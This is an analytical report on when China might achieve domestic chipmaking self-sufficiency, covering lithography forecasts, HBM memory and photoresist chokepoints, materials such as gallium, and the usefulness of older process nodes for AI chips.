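| EUV, industry, late | 2021, start of Huawei's serious involvement | 23 years, as above | 2044 |
| EUV, product, early | 2025, Shenzhen prototype | 12 years, from ASML's demonstration machines as of 2008 to TSMC's 5 nm chips (2020) | 2037 |
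| EUV, product, late | 2025, Shenzhen prototype | 14 years, from ASML's demonstration machines as of 2006 to TSMC's 5 nm chips (2020) | 2039 |

The forecasters concluded that the mid-2030s are a sensible starting point for DUV and the late 2030s for EUV. They call these dates base rates, which anyone with better information should adjust. Others don't always treat them so carefully. The headline of *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (James, 2026) gave 2038 for a viable 7 nm-capable machine, which matches the latest of the four DUV dates and is three years after the middle of the range.

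### What the additions assume

All eight sums assume that China stays the same number of years behind, which means it will take exactly as long from here on as ASML did. In the product method for DUV, China's 2025 machine resembles ASML's 2007 machine, so China is 18 years behind. TSMC made 7 nm chips in 2018, and adding 18 years gives 2036 for China. For EUV, the lag is 17 or 19 years.

That assumption is weaker for DUV than for EUV. In 1991 nobody was trying to build a machine for 7 nm chips. The industry moved to each new node when customers were ready to pay for it, and 7 nm was worth making only by about 2018. Much of the 27 or 30 years therefore reflects the pace of the chip market rather than the difficulty of building the machine. A follower with a fixed target could skip some of the intermediate nodes. ASML and its customers wanted the finished EUV machine from the start and were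 years late, so its development time is a better measure of how hard it is to build.

It is also hard to judge from a single precedent how much such projects vary. The range of 2037 to 2039 for EUV understates the uncertainty, because its width reflects only the choice between the demonstration machines of 2006 and 2008. A second company, had one finished, might easily have taken two-thirds as long as the first, or one and a half times as long, which would widen the range to 2033–2046. These dates also assume that China succeeds. Nikon and Canon gave up, and although China has less reason to, it could still fail for technical reasons.

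The starting points are debatable too. ASML told Reuters, in the investigation reposted on SemiWiki, that it built its first working EUV prototype in 2001. If the Shenzhen machine is equivalent to that prototype, China is 19 years from 5 nm production and would reach it in 2044. If it is closer to the pre-production machine that ASML shipped in 2010, China would reach it in 2035. The forecasters rejected 2010 because the Shenzhen machine relies so heavily on foreign parts, which is reasonable, but nobody outside the project knows enough to be sure.

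The biggest question is how much faster or slower than ASML a follower would go. China can copy much of what ASML learned, has state funding and can use AI tools that ASML lacked in the 2010s, but it is short of experienced suppliers. Export controls on deposition, etching and measurement equipment also hold it back, because a lithography team can't test its machine properly if the rest of the production line isn't good enough. Poor yields leave the team with fewer useful test wafers and make it harder to tell whether the lithography machine or another step spoiled a wafer.

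Nobody knows how these effects add up, but it is easy to see what different speeds would do to the product method:

| China's pace from 2025, compared with ASML's | 7 nm-capable DUV | EUV |
|---|---|---|
| Three quarters as fast | 2036–2040 | 2041–2044 |
| The same | 2033–2036 | 2037–2039 |
| One and a half times as fast | 2030–2032 | 2033–2034 |
| Twice as fast | 2029–2031 | 2031–2032 |

Even if China moved twice as fast as ASML did, it would not have EUV machines in large-scale use before the 2030s. To reach that point by the end of 2029, it would have to do in five years what took ASML 12 to 14. AI Futures Project asks for strong justification from anyone who predicts Chinese EUV in the 2020s, and most of these objections don't undermine that advice. They give more reason to doubt confident forecasts of the late 2030s.

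### Whether the July machines change the forecast

The news from Aishengna could make the DUV date earlier or later, depending on which ASML machine the new one resembles. The *Financial Times* had compared Yuliangsheng's design to the NXT:1950i, which AI Futures Project says ASML first shipped in 2009. The forecasters expected China to have a machine like that in 2027. If it arrived in 2026 instead, the product method gives 2032 for a 7 nm-capable machine (2026 + 6) and 2035 for commercial production (2026 + 9), both one year earlier than before.

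But the July machines are also the first immersion machines that a Chinese company has built in series, so they could also be compared with ASML's first immersion machine, which shipped in 2004. With that comparison, the same calculation gives 2037 and 2040. Without figures for speed and overlay, it is hard to tell which comparison is right. The start of production is good evidence that the programme is on schedule or slightly ahead, but only weak evidence of how soon SMIC could make 7 nm chips without ASML.

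James suggests watching for production wafers from SMIC, Hua Hong or CXMT with published throughput and yield figures, and for deliveries close to the 20 machines planned for 2027. AI Futures Project likewise thinks SMIC using many domestic machines would mean far more than another announcement by a toolmaker.

### Other forecasts and what they count

*How to Forecast China's Lithography Leap*, published in May 2026 by the American research institute RAND, compared two ways of forecasting. In autumn 2024, six experts answered two questions using a version of the Delphi method, with three rounds of anonymous forecasts in one day and discussion between rounds. About 80 members of the public, half of them with a record of accurate forecasts, had five weeks to answer the same questions online.

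In *Will a Chinese organization produce DUV (ArFi) photolithography machines* (2024), the RAND Forecasting Initiative asked whether an organisation based in China would, before 2026, produce immersion DUV machines that could expose at least 140 wafers an hour. Its question on EUV, *Will a Chinese organization produce EUV photolithography machines* (2024), set the threshold at 90 wafers an hour and the deadline at the start of 2030. Both thresholds were about half the speed of ASML's latest machines, and machines used only for research or demonstration did not count.

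In RAND's forecast on Chinese lithography, the crowd gave DUV a 37 percent chance and EUV 45 percent, while the experts gave them 25 and 10 percent, according to 网易's *兰德想预测中国光刻机的未来，但它问错了问题* (2026), a Chinese commentary critical of the question RAND asked. The experts thought there was too little time. Many of the crowd's more optimistic members joined in the last week and argued that political will and money would make up for the lack of time.

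The DUV deadline passed without a qualifying machine, which RAND counted as a success for the experts. This is weak evidence that they forecast better than the crowd, because they had given that outcome a 75 percent chance, only 1.2 times the crowd's 63 percent. The two groups differ far more on EUV, but the answer won't be known until 2030. Both made their forecasts a year before Reuters revealed the Shenzhen prototype, so even the experts might now give EUV success a higher chance.

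The commentary makes other criticisms of the study. One expert began with a 75 percent chance for EUV, and by the third round the whole panel was between 10 and 15 percent. Good arguments may have caused the shift, or group pressure may have, particularly as RAND had added an open discussion to a method that relies on anonymity. Nearly two thirds of the crowd were under 36, and RAND knew little about their technical background. The commentary's main objection is that China already has hundreds of ASML's DUV machines. It cites an American Enterprise Institute estimate that the 90 or so bought in 2024 alone could support millions of 7 nm wafers. By that reasoning, whether China can build its own lithography machines matters much less. This is a fair point for as long as the machines it already has keep working.

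Forecasters on the public prediction site Metaculus are much more optimistic. In June 2026, they gave an 87 percent chance that a Chinese fab would have a volume production process using EUV before 2033. Their median answer to a separate question on domestic EUV was May 2027, but AI Futures Project points out that that question depends on the phrase "fully functional", which a single prototype might satisfy.

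Two well-known forecasts by individuals are even vaguer. In 2024 ASML's chief executive suggested that China was 10 to 15 years behind. This could mean that China will reach the 2024 level between 2034 and 2039. It could also mean that China reaches each milestone 10 to 15 years after the leaders, which would put its 5 nm production with EUV between 2030 and 2035, since TSMC began in 2020. In March 2026 Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis predicted that China would have fully domestic DUV machines and "pre-commercial" EUV machines by 2030. ASML's EUV machines were pre-commercial from 2006 to 2019, so Patel could be right even if commercial use is still a decade away in 2030.

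A table of the EUV forecasts shows how much the required achievement varies:

| Forecast | What has to happen | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, June 2026 | China has domestic EUV | May 2027 |
| Dylan Patel, March 2026 | Chinese EUV machines are "pre-commercial" | by 2030 |
| RAND's experts, 2024 | Chinese machines can expose 90 wafers an hour | 10% before 2030 |
| RAND's crowd, 2024 | Chinese machines can expose 90 wafers an hour | 45% before 2030 |
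| Metaculus, June 2026 | a Chinese fab uses EUV in volume production | 87% before 2033 |
| AI Futures Project, June 2026 | Chinese machines are in large-scale commercial use for 5 nm chips | 2037–2044 |

Some of these forecasts are compatible because they cover different milestones. China could have a working prototype in 2027, sell pre-commercial machines in 2030 and reach large-scale production only in 2038. The DUV forecasts also use different standards. RAND's DUV question did not mention a process node or the origin of the parts, so a fast enough version of Aishengna's 28 nm machine, with its many Japanese components, could meet RAND's standard years before it met AI Futures Project's.

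The last two rows do disagree. Part of the difference could come from the wording, because the Metaculus question doesn't require a Chinese machine, and Chinese fabs might get ASML's if the Dutch government changed its policy. The requirement for 5 nm chips explains only about a year of the difference, since the first products made with EUV appeared in 2019 and TSMC's 5 nm chips in 2020. ASML took 11 to 13 years to get from its demonstration machines to those first products. To do the same before 2033, China would have less than eight years from 2025, so it would have to go about one and a half times as fast. The main disagreement is about whether a follower can go that fast. It seems quite possible, but 87 percent is a high probability for something no follower has done.

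### What Beijing wants and what its industry asks for

Official Chinese targets have been poor forecasts. The Made in China 2025 plan called for China to meet 40 percent of its own chip demand by 2020 and 70 percent by 2025, and for Chinese companies to reach the top international level in lithography, including EUV, by 2030. The targets were unrealistic, according to a Hoover Institution study of China's chip policy. The government's newer goal, to make working chips with the Shenzhen prototype by 2028, is more modest.

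In early 2026, the co-founder of SMIC and the heads of the toolmaker Naura, the memory maker YMTC and the design-software company Empyrean published an article with professors from Tsinghua and Peking universities. They claimed breakthroughs in EUV lasers, stages and optics, and wrote that China must work out how to integrate them during the five-year plan that ends in 2030, according to a news report reposted on SemiWiki. They proposed a secure domestic supply chain at 28 nm, stable production at 14 nm and a trial 7 nm line that uses only domestic equipment.

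A trial line in 2030 would be consistent with large-scale 7 nm production on Chinese DUV machines in the early 2030s, near the early end of AI Futures Project's range. It gives little support for commercial EUV by then. These executives know the industry well, and James quotes them calling China's toolmakers "small, fragmented, and weak". But they also wanted the government to concentrate more money on the industry, which gave them some reason to sound pessimistic about the present and to propose goals ambitious enough to attract funding.

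### Latecomers that can buy the machines

Japan shows how fast a latecomer can advance when suppliers cooperate. Japanese chipmakers had stopped at about the 40 nm node in logic chips when eight Japanese companies set up Rapidus in 2022 to make 2 nm chips. IBM licensed its 2 nm technology to Rapidus and trained its engineers in New York State. ASML delivered an EUV machine to the Rapidus fab in Hokkaido in December 2024. In July 2025, about three years after it was founded, Rapidus announced working 2 nm test transistors, the most advanced kind.

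A working transistor is only a prototype, however. Rapidus planned volume production for 2027, and the hard parts before then are achieving good yield and finding customers. Even Samsung, with decades of experience, had trouble with yield at 3 nm. Rapidus also needs about 5 trillion yen, most of which private investors were reluctant to provide, so the Japanese government has paid for most of the early work. Rapidus may end up with a fab that works but loses money, which hardly matters for chip controls as long as the government keeps paying.

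India has been free to buy chipmaking machines for much longer than Rapidus has existed, but it has achieved much less. Its state-owned chipmaker in Mohali began production in 1984, lost its fab to a fire in 1989 and never got beyond 180 nm. A plan by the mining group Vedanta and the Taiwanese manufacturer Foxconn to build a large fab collapsed in 2023. In 2024 the government approved a fab in Gujarat, which Tata Electronics is building with the Taiwanese chipmaker PSMC for about 910 billion rupees ($11 billion). PSMC supplies the manufacturing processes, down to 28 nm, and trains the staff. The central government pays half the cost.

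For most of that time, India was allowed to buy lithography machines but lacked a partner with a working process and someone willing to pay, so access to machines is not enough. It also isn't clear how much of Rapidus's speed came from ASML's machine and how much from IBM's process. An embargo on the machine alone would leave a country like Japan with many of the other things it needs to make chips.

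### Russia's attempt without them

Unlike Japan and India, which can buy chipmaking machines, Russia has to build its own. Its most advanced commercial chips are at about the 90 nm node and are made on old foreign equipment. In 2025 a centre in Zelenograd, near Moscow, worked with the Belarusian company Planar to complete a lithography machine for the 350 nm node, which the leading chipmakers used in about 1995. The centre planned a 130 nm machine for 2026.

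Russia's published plans are far more ambitious. A roadmap from the Institute for Physics of Microstructures in Nizhny Novgorod skips immersion DUV and moves directly to light with a wavelength of 11.2 nm, slightly shorter than ASML's 13.5 nm. By the Rayleigh criterion, this would make features 17 percent smaller with the same optics. The light would come from a xenon plasma. ASML dropped xenon for tin because tin produces more of the light that ASML's mirrors reflect. Xenon contaminates the machine less and performs better at 11.2 nm, but the shorter wavelength also needs different mirrors and probably different photoresist. Russia would have to develop all of these without the suppliers that ASML built up.

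| Period | Process node | Wafers per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 2026–2028 | 40 nm | more than 5 |
| 2029–2032 | 28 nm, possibly 14 nm | more than 50 |
| 2033–2036 | below 10 nm | more than 100 |

The world's chip industry took about 25 years to get from 350 nm in 1995 to commercial 5 nm chips made with EUV in 2020. Counting from Russia's 350 nm machine of 2025, the product method therefore gives a date of about 2050, compared with 2036 in the roadmap. To meet the roadmap's date, Russia would have to move more than twice as fast as the rest of the world did with all its suppliers cooperating, and nothing in its recent record suggests that it can. The roadmap describes what physicists think is possible and shouldn't be read as a forecast of what Russian factories will do.

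### What denying machines achieves

Japan reached a 2 nm test transistor in three years with foreign machines, while Russia, working without them, did not finish a 350 nm machine until 2025. The two countries differ in too many other ways for this comparison to show how much denying machines slows a country down. Japan has world-class suppliers of chipmaking materials and equipment. Russia has a small chip market and a war to pay for, and many of its engineers have emigrated.

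China offers a fairer comparison between buying machines and building them because both happened in the same country. SMIC, which could buy ASML's DUV machines, went from 28 nm to 7 nm chips in about five years. SMEE, which had to build such machines, began in 2002 and in December 2025 was selling the government a machine with a resolution of 110 nm. SMIC's ability to buy from ASML probably also held SMEE back by leaving it without a demanding customer.

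Export controls and the state support they prompted seem to have created Chinese competitors in etching and deposition equipment within a few years. Chinese equipment made up about 10 percent of Chinese fabs' equipment purchases in 2022 and 35 percent in 2025, according to industry association figures that James reports. The share passed 40 percent in etching and deposition, and Naura overtook the American company KLA to become the world's fifth-largest equipment maker.

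Export controls have held up best in lithography. Chinese toolmakers had only an 18 percent share there in 2025, mostly from machines for older chips and packaging. But since the end of 2025, China has required chipmakers adding new capacity to buy at least half the equipment for it from domestic companies, so Aishengna will have customers even if its machines are mediocre. For most of SMEE's history, Chinese chipmakers gave it hardly any of the wafers a toolmaker needs to find faults, but the controls now give them a reason to supply Aishengna with thousands.

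## Memory, materials and the other inputs

Good lithography machines alone would not let SMIC make an AI processor without foreign help. SMIC would also need tools that find defects on wafers, a supplier of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and photoresist, most of which comes from Japan. If any of these is missing, SMIC can't finish the chip. When China can do without foreign suppliers therefore depends on the input that takes it longest to replace.

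### The missing part

Suppose an AI chip needs n inputs, and China can make them well enough and in sufficient quantity from the years t₁, t₂, …, tₙ. It can then make the whole chip by itself from the year

T = max(t₁, t₂, …, tₙ)

Similarly, the scarcest input limits output in a given year. If Chinese companies could make processor dies for 2 million chips, packaging for 1 million and memory for 300,000 (invented numbers), they could finish only 300,000 chips, and building another logic fab would not increase that number.

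A long list of inputs also makes delay more likely. If seven inputs each independently had a 90 percent chance of being ready by some year, the chance of all seven being ready would be 0.9⁷, or about 48 percent. The real figure would probably be higher, because the same government money supports all of them and they tend to succeed or fail together.

Self-sufficiency percentages can mislead for the same reason. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, wants roughly 70 percent self-sufficiency by 2028, and American Affairs' *Innovation under Pressure* (2026) describes that as attainable in some areas. But a new fab that gets 70 percent of its machines from Chinese companies still can't open without the other 30 percent.

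The rule assumes that a country gets none of the missing input and can't do without it. Neither assumption has held for China's memory supply. The United States signalled for nine months that it would restrict HBM, then left a month between announcing the rules in December 2024 and applying them, according to AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026). Chinese companies used the time to stockpile 13 million stacks, 7 million of them in the final month, The Decoder reports. Huawei's Ascend 910C needs eight stacks, so the stockpile was enough for 1.6 million chips, or two years of Huawei's output at the 2025 rate.

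Smuggling added to China's supply of HBM. The controls covered HBM sold on its own but not HBM attached to a processor. Several Taiwanese companies reportedly used this gap by loosely attaching Samsung's stacks to very simple chips, which buyers in China then removed. That route seems to have closed, but others remain. Huawei also redesigned one product to avoid HBM and uses slower memory in one version of its newest chip.

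Stockpiling or smuggling an input only delays running out of it. A redesign can permanently remove the need for the input, though it usually reduces performance somewhat. Stockpiling works better for memory stacks, which keep for years, than for photoresist, which usually expires within about a year.

### How a memory stack works

Because an HBM stack sits right beside the processor, it can have 1,024 data wires, or 2,048 in the newest generation, HBM4. An ordinary memory module on the circuit board has 64. HBM3E, the generation before HBM4, can send about 9.6 billion bits a second over each wire, so one stack delivers 1,024 × 9.6 / 8, or about 1,230 gigabytes a second.

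To make a stack, the manufacturer etches thousands of narrow holes into wafers of DRAM and fills them with copper to form vertical wires called through-silicon vias. The manufacturer then grinds the wafers down to a few hundredths of a millimetre, so that the copper reaches the back, and stacks and bonds 8 or 12 of the thin dies with their vias lined up. A logic die at the bottom passes data between the stack and the processor.

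Stacking is the hardest step because a single bad layer or joint can ruin everything above and below it. The yield follows the same formula as for the extra steps of multipatterning, pⁿ, where p is now the success rate of each layer and n the number of layers:

| Success rate of each layer | Stacks of 8 that work | Stacks of 12 that work |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 92% | 89% |
| 97% | 78% | 69% |
| 95% | 66% | 54% |
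| 90% | 43% | 28% |
| 85% | 27% | 14% |

SK Hynix, the market leader, gets a yield of around 70 percent on HBM3E, while its Chinese competitor CXMT gets 20 to 30 percent, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026). In this simple model with 12 layers, SK Hynix gets 97 percent of layers right and CXMT about 90 percent. A small difference in skill at each layer can therefore produce a large difference in output.

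### CXMT's progress

CXMT, now China's leading maker of DRAM, has existed only since 2016, as SemiAnalysis notes. In early 2026 it was still making second-generation HBM, comparable to what South Korean companies first made in 2016. As of October 2025, it planned to start mass production of the next generation, HBM3, in 2026 and finish developing HBM3E in 2027, according to DIGITIMES.

CXMT reached HBM3E early. The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported in August 2026 that the company was making small quantities, and Reuters reported in October that limited production would begin within two months. But in tests CXMT's product performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3, and Samsung was already selling HBM4. Starting production when three quarters of the stacks fail makes commercial sense only if customers are desperate, and they seem to be. HBM from unofficial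 channels can cost several times the normal price, and Huawei and three other Chinese designers have raised their AI chip prices by 20 to 50 percent.

A low yield also leaves a lot of room for improvement. If CXMT raised its yield from 25 to 70 percent, the same wafers would produce 2.8 times as many good stacks. Forecasts that extrapolate from its current output could therefore be much too low.

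CXMT prints its memory with imported ASML machines and, according to American Affairs, the company has had no access to American equipment since January 2025. One analysis cited by AI Frontiers estimated that CXMT had enough equipment to produce HBM through 2026 or 2027, after which expanding production and moving to newer generations would get harder. Newer HBM stacks will probably need hybrid bonding, which joins the copper in neighbouring dies directly and makes the stack thinner. The December 2024 controls did not cover hybrid bonding machines.

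Chinese companies such as Naura are also developing tools to assemble HBM stacks. Tom's Hardware expected volume production of HBM3 in 2026 or 2027, but warned that assembly could limit supply even if CXMT made good enough dies. Figures for China's memory capacity can be misleading because they count DRAM wafers long before they become stacks that customers will accept.

### How far memory limits Chinese AI chips

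Epoch AI estimated Huawei's 2026 production by adding up what each source of memory could support:

| Source of memory | Ascend chips in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Slower memory without stacking, probably from CXMT | 750,000 |
| Stockpiled HBM, and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Other smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Only 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips use Chinese HBM. In February, AI Frontiers guessed that Chinese HBM would be enough for about 600,000 AI chips in 2026 across all designers, while SemiAnalysis forecast 250,000 to 300,000. The lower forecast looks closer, since CXMT was only beginning limited production of HBM3E near the end of the year.

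The chips with slower memory are useful for a narrower range of work. When a chatbot answers a question, it first processes the whole prompt at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic for each byte the chip reads. It then writes the answer piece by piece, and must read much of the model from memory again for each piece. Huawei designed the Ascend 950PR, which moves 1.6 terabytes a second, to process prompts. It saves its scarce HBM for the 950DT, which moves 4 terabytes a second.

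The Decoder reports that in trade talks Beijing pushed for looser restrictions on HBM, but not on lithography machines or access to TSMC, which is some evidence that memory is the tightest limit. SMIC's apparent shortage of capacity is evidence against this, but the stockpile that hid the memory shortage in 2025 should run out in 2026, which will probably tighten the memory limit.

Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei had to rely on Chinese HBM alone, its output of computing power would stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028, though the reason for the gap would change. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM and gets 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, so its output is nearly 200 times Huawei's. By 2028 the estimates are 11 times as much HBM and 9 times as much computing power per gigabyte, or roughly 100 times the output. Extra memory would help Huawei less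 at that point, because its processors would be so much weaker than Nvidia's.

Smuggling high-bandwidth memory (HBM) wouldn't close Huawei's gap with Nvidia. Even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM as its domestic suppliers provided in 2028, at a cost of over $40 billion, its output would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

The memory chokepoint looks much less durable in absolute terms. An optimistic scenario for 2030, with 18 times as many Chinese wafers going into HBM as at the end of 2026, would give Huawei the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s a year, at least half of Nvidia's 2026 output. The chokepoint could therefore help preserve an American lead through 2030 but no longer do much to stop China from reaching a fixed amount of compute.

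### Why Chinese etching tools caught up and resists did not

Lam Research, Applied Materials and Tokyo Electron lead the market for etching and deposition tools. Their strongest Chinese competitors are AMEC in etching and Naura in deposition, and Chinese suppliers already have over 40 percent of their home market. The hardest jobs are etching very deep, narrow holes evenly across a wafer and growing films a few atoms thick.

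Chinese-made tools of all kinds rose from about 25 to 35 percent of those installed in China's fabs in one year, Wang (2026) reports in *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs*. Their share of spending is only about 23 percent, according to 이 (2026) in *中 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'*. Chinese fabs still import the most expensive machines, especially for lithography, which probably explains part of the difference.

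Photoresist is a very different story. Each kind of light needs its own resist, and China's share falls as the wavelength gets shorter:

| Wavelength of light | Chinese share of resist used in China |
|---|---|
| 436 and 365 nm (old chips, coarse layers) | 20–25% |
| 248 nm | about 3% |
| 193 nm (DUV machines for the finest layers) | under 1% |
| 13.5 nm (EUV) | none |

The first three figures come from an industry association, as cited in a July 2026 note from the brokerage Founder Securities. 中财网's *光刻胶国产替代加速 ArF验证突破引爆供应链重构* (2026) gives a higher share for the oldest resists, over 30 percent, and matches the association's figure for 193 nm resists. A 7 nm process can need immersion resist for more than 35 layers, so SMIC's advanced chips depend almost entirely on imports. Japanese firms have 76 percent of the Chinese market.

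Making a resist's ingredients, above all the resins and the smaller molecules that form them, is harder than mixing the resist, according to 中财网's *三井并购JSR加速光刻胶供应链重构 国产替代逻辑升维* (2026). These ingredients have to be extremely pure and the same in every batch. A Chinese company that mixes resist at home but buys its resin from Japan still depends on Japan for an earlier step in production.

China has done better with complicated chipmaking machines than with photoresist, partly because of chemistry but also because of money and timing. Its entire market for chip photoresist was worth about 5.6 billion yuan ($780 million) in 2024, while its fabs spend tens of billions of dollars a year on equipment, so a new resist supplier has much less to gain than a new equipment maker.

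Chipmakers also have little reason to try new resists. Resist is a small part of a chip's cost, so switching to a cheaper one saves little, and a bad one can ruin many wafers. In 2019 TSMC expected a single contaminated batch of resist to cut its revenue for the quarter by about $550 million. Suppliers also adjust each resist to a customer's process, as SemiAnalysis explained in 2023, so even a good new resist needs months of joint work. A fab can try a new etching machine more safely by using it on an undemanding layer and comparing the wafers with those from the machine next to it.

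The biggest difference may be that Chinese fabs lost access to American etching and deposition tools and had to find replacements, while Japanese companies kept selling them photoresist. American Affairs quotes an industry insider who called the shift to Chinese tools the "largest unforced technology transfer in history". YMTC, which makes flash memory, has worked without new American equipment since 2022 and has given Chinese toolmakers a place to gain experience.

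If so, the low figures for resist partly reflect how little China needed to make its own. That need is growing. Since late 2025 Japan has required case-by-case approval for exports of resists for 193 nm and EUV light, and approval can take 90 days. Chinese fabs have begun adjusting their processes to suit domestic resists, and those for 193 nm light are in trials at leading fabs. Brokerages expect rapid growth, but they also recommend the companies' shares, so their forecasts may be biased.

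SemiAnalysis argued in 2023 that Japan could shut down any country's chipmaking by withholding photoresist. Because resist expires, a full ban would work faster than a ban on lithography machines, and it would also affect the machines China already has. It is harder to say how long the ban would work. Chinese equipment makers made quick gains once fabs had to look for domestic tools, but China's production of resist for 193 nm light is starting from almost nothing.

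### Masks, inspection, software and packaging

China has a substantial photomask industry for ordinary chips but is weak in EUV masks, which need almost flawless blanks and special machines to write the pattern. A single electron beam takes too long to write such a complicated pattern, so mask makers increasingly use machines with many beams. IMS Nanofabrication, an Austrian company that Intel controls, leads this market, and NuFlare of Japan is its main rival. American Affairs found no Chinese company with a comparable machine proven in production. China would probably have to use machines it has already imported or order masks from abroad. The lack of EUV masks doesn't hold back SMIC's current chips, but a Chinese EUV machine would be useless without them.

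Chipmakers depend heavily on the American company KLA for inspection and measurement. Chinese firms have developed measurement tools for use with multipatterning, but finding tiny defects quickly is much harder. A 10 nm flaw on a 300 mm wafer is like a 15-centimetre object in the continental United States, and a fab can't wait days for the result. EUV masks are even harder to inspect, because a bump buried under the mirror layers can spoil the print without being visible on the surface. Poor inspection also slows work on every other input, because engineers need to find defects before they can fix them.

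Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens still dominate design software. The best-known Chinese supplier is Empyrean. SiCarrier, a toolmaker linked to Huawei, offers advanced software for making chips easier to test, reportedly developed by Huawei's chip-design arm, HiSilicon. Chinese announcements can mislead, though. In 2025 the press presented SiCarrier software as a breakthrough in chip design when it was for designing circuit boards. The hardest task for Chinese suppliers is covering the whole path from logic to layout for a new process, using accurate data from the fab. Software is probably a weak chokepoint, because copies already in China keep working, at least for existing processes. HiSilicon also likely has the full source code of one major foreign vendor's tools, according to American Affairs.

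Advanced packaging is probably much easier to copy than EUV lithography, even though TSMC has a 90 percent share of it. The processor and its HBM sit on a shared interposer, a thin piece of silicon with dense wiring. Ordinary packaging can't fit enough connections, as Epoch AI explains, and packaging was the main limit on the world's AI chip supply in late 2024 and early 2025. But the wires on an interposer are far coarser than those in a processor, so packaging companies don't need the best lithography machines. SMEE already sells machines for this work and showed new ones in November 2026, according to DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026).

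Large packages are hard to assemble reliably. Huawei wants the Ascend 970 of 2028 to be four times as fast as the 950, but SMIC's next process will add only about 20 percent to transistor density. Most of the remaining factor of 3.3 has to come from larger dies or more dies in each package. If assembly fails, Huawei can lose every good part in the package, including the HBM, which is the input China has least of. Memory also made up 63 percent of spending on components for leading American AI chips in late 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate.

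### The chokepoints that China holds

Some chokepoints favour China. China produces about 99 percent of the world's gallium and processes 90 percent of rare earths (metals used in strong magnets and other products) and 93 percent of graphite for batteries. It began requiring export licences for gallium in 2023 and banned gallium exports to the United States in 2024, after which the price outside China rose sharply.

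Akimitsu asked whether this concentration comes from geology or from where companies built their plants, and compared China's share at each stage:

| | Reserves in the ground | Mining | Refining or processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphite | 32% | 78% | 93% |
| Rare earths | 52% | 69% | 90% |

The same pattern holds for cobalt, where China has 1.3 percent of the world's reserves but refines 79 percent of the metal. Gallium has no mines of its own because it is a by-product of aluminium refining. Western companies refine about a third of the world's alumina, the intermediate product in making aluminium, but recover almost none of the gallium in it. Akimitsu cites an assessment that existing aluminium and zinc production could supply five times current gallium output.

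So other countries could build their own supply, and Akimitsu concludes that industrial policy can undo the concentration. The argument is convincing but gives little indication of how long this would take. ASML's monopoly doesn't come from geology either, but many companies outside China already know how to refine metals, while nobody outside ASML's network knows how to build a working commercial EUV machine.

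Gallium should be the quickest to replace, since it needs only extra equipment at existing plants. The world produces only about 909 tonnes a year, or a few dozen truckloads, so a stockpile could meet demand until that equipment is running. Graphite and rare earths would take longer. Opening a mine takes four to five years at a known deposit and a decade or more if exploration has to come first, and refineries must be built too. Manufacturing graphite from petroleum coke avoids mining but needs cheap electricity, and China already makes over 90 percent of the synthetic graphite for batteries. Magnets without rare earths are only about a tenth as strong.

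With steady funding for alternative supply, China's hold on gallium might last a few years and its hold on the other two perhaps five to fifteen. By comparison, most forecasts put large-scale use of Chinese EUV machines in the 2030s or later. But private investors have little reason to provide that funding. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan all stopped producing gallium when cheaper Chinese metal appeared, and China could drive out new refineries in the same way. A refining chokepoint that other countries could break in five years may last for decades if nobody pays for the more expensive supply.

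Lowering prices or resuming sales might also help restore a chokepoint in lithography. Chinese fabs might go back to buying ASML's machines if the Netherlands lifted its restrictions. Beijing's quota for domestic equipment makes this less likely, and Chinese engineers would keep what they had learned while the restrictions were in place.

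## How well older process nodes serve AI training

The Chinese chipmaker SMIC already makes 14 nm and 7 nm chips with imported DUV machines. If China can train the AI it wants by using a few older chips in place of each 3 nm chip, at an affordable cost, EUV lithography loses much of its value as a chokepoint, even if China never masters it.

### What a newer node buys

Smaller transistors let a designer fit more arithmetic circuits on a die of the same size. Each transistor also needs less electric charge to switch, so it uses less energy and switches faster.

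*Defying Moore*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, makes the case for AI chips at the 12 nm node. It compares five nodes, with all values relative to 12 nm:

| | 16 nm | 12 nm | 7 nm | 5 nm | 3 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a wafer | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.69 | 2.11 | 2.62 |
| Cost of a transistor | 1.16 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Area | 1.16 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Power | 1.29 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
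| Switching delay | 1.25 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.45 |

From the 5 nm node to the 3 nm node, a transistor's area falls by about a third, but its cost falls by only 4 percent and its power use doesn't change.

The figures for the newest nodes are rough, because they rest on 2017 scaling equations that covered nodes only down to 7 nm and on a 2019 press article about future costs. They are also not quite consistent. A transistor with 0.14 times the area, on a wafer that costs 2.62 times as much, should cost 0.37 times as much, not 0.50, unless yield is much worse. The density gain also looks too large. The table implies that a 3 nm chip has 2.9 times as many transistors per square millimetre as a 7 nm chip. According to Epoch AI, TSMC's 3 nm N3P process has 224 million per square millimetre, only twice as many as SMIC's N+3, though N+3 is unusually dense for a 7 nm process.

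Newer nodes used to bring much larger gains. Until the mid-2000s, engineers could lower the voltage each time they shrank the transistors, so a chip with twice as many transistors drew about the same power, a pattern known as Dennard scaling. Voltage can't fall much further now because the transistors would leak too much current when switched off. As a result, heat limits how many of them can run at full speed.

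Wires and memory also improve more slowly than arithmetic circuits as transistors shrink, and AI chips spend a lot of energy moving data. In *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026) measured an extreme case, an Nvidia B300 running a small language model for a single user. The chip used 994 millijoules for each token (a word or part of one), while the arithmetic needed only 0.89. Their start-up is designing a competing chip. Training also keeps a chip much busier than one conversation does, so the measurement is weak evidence about training. But it shows how much energy can go to things that smaller transistors barely improve.

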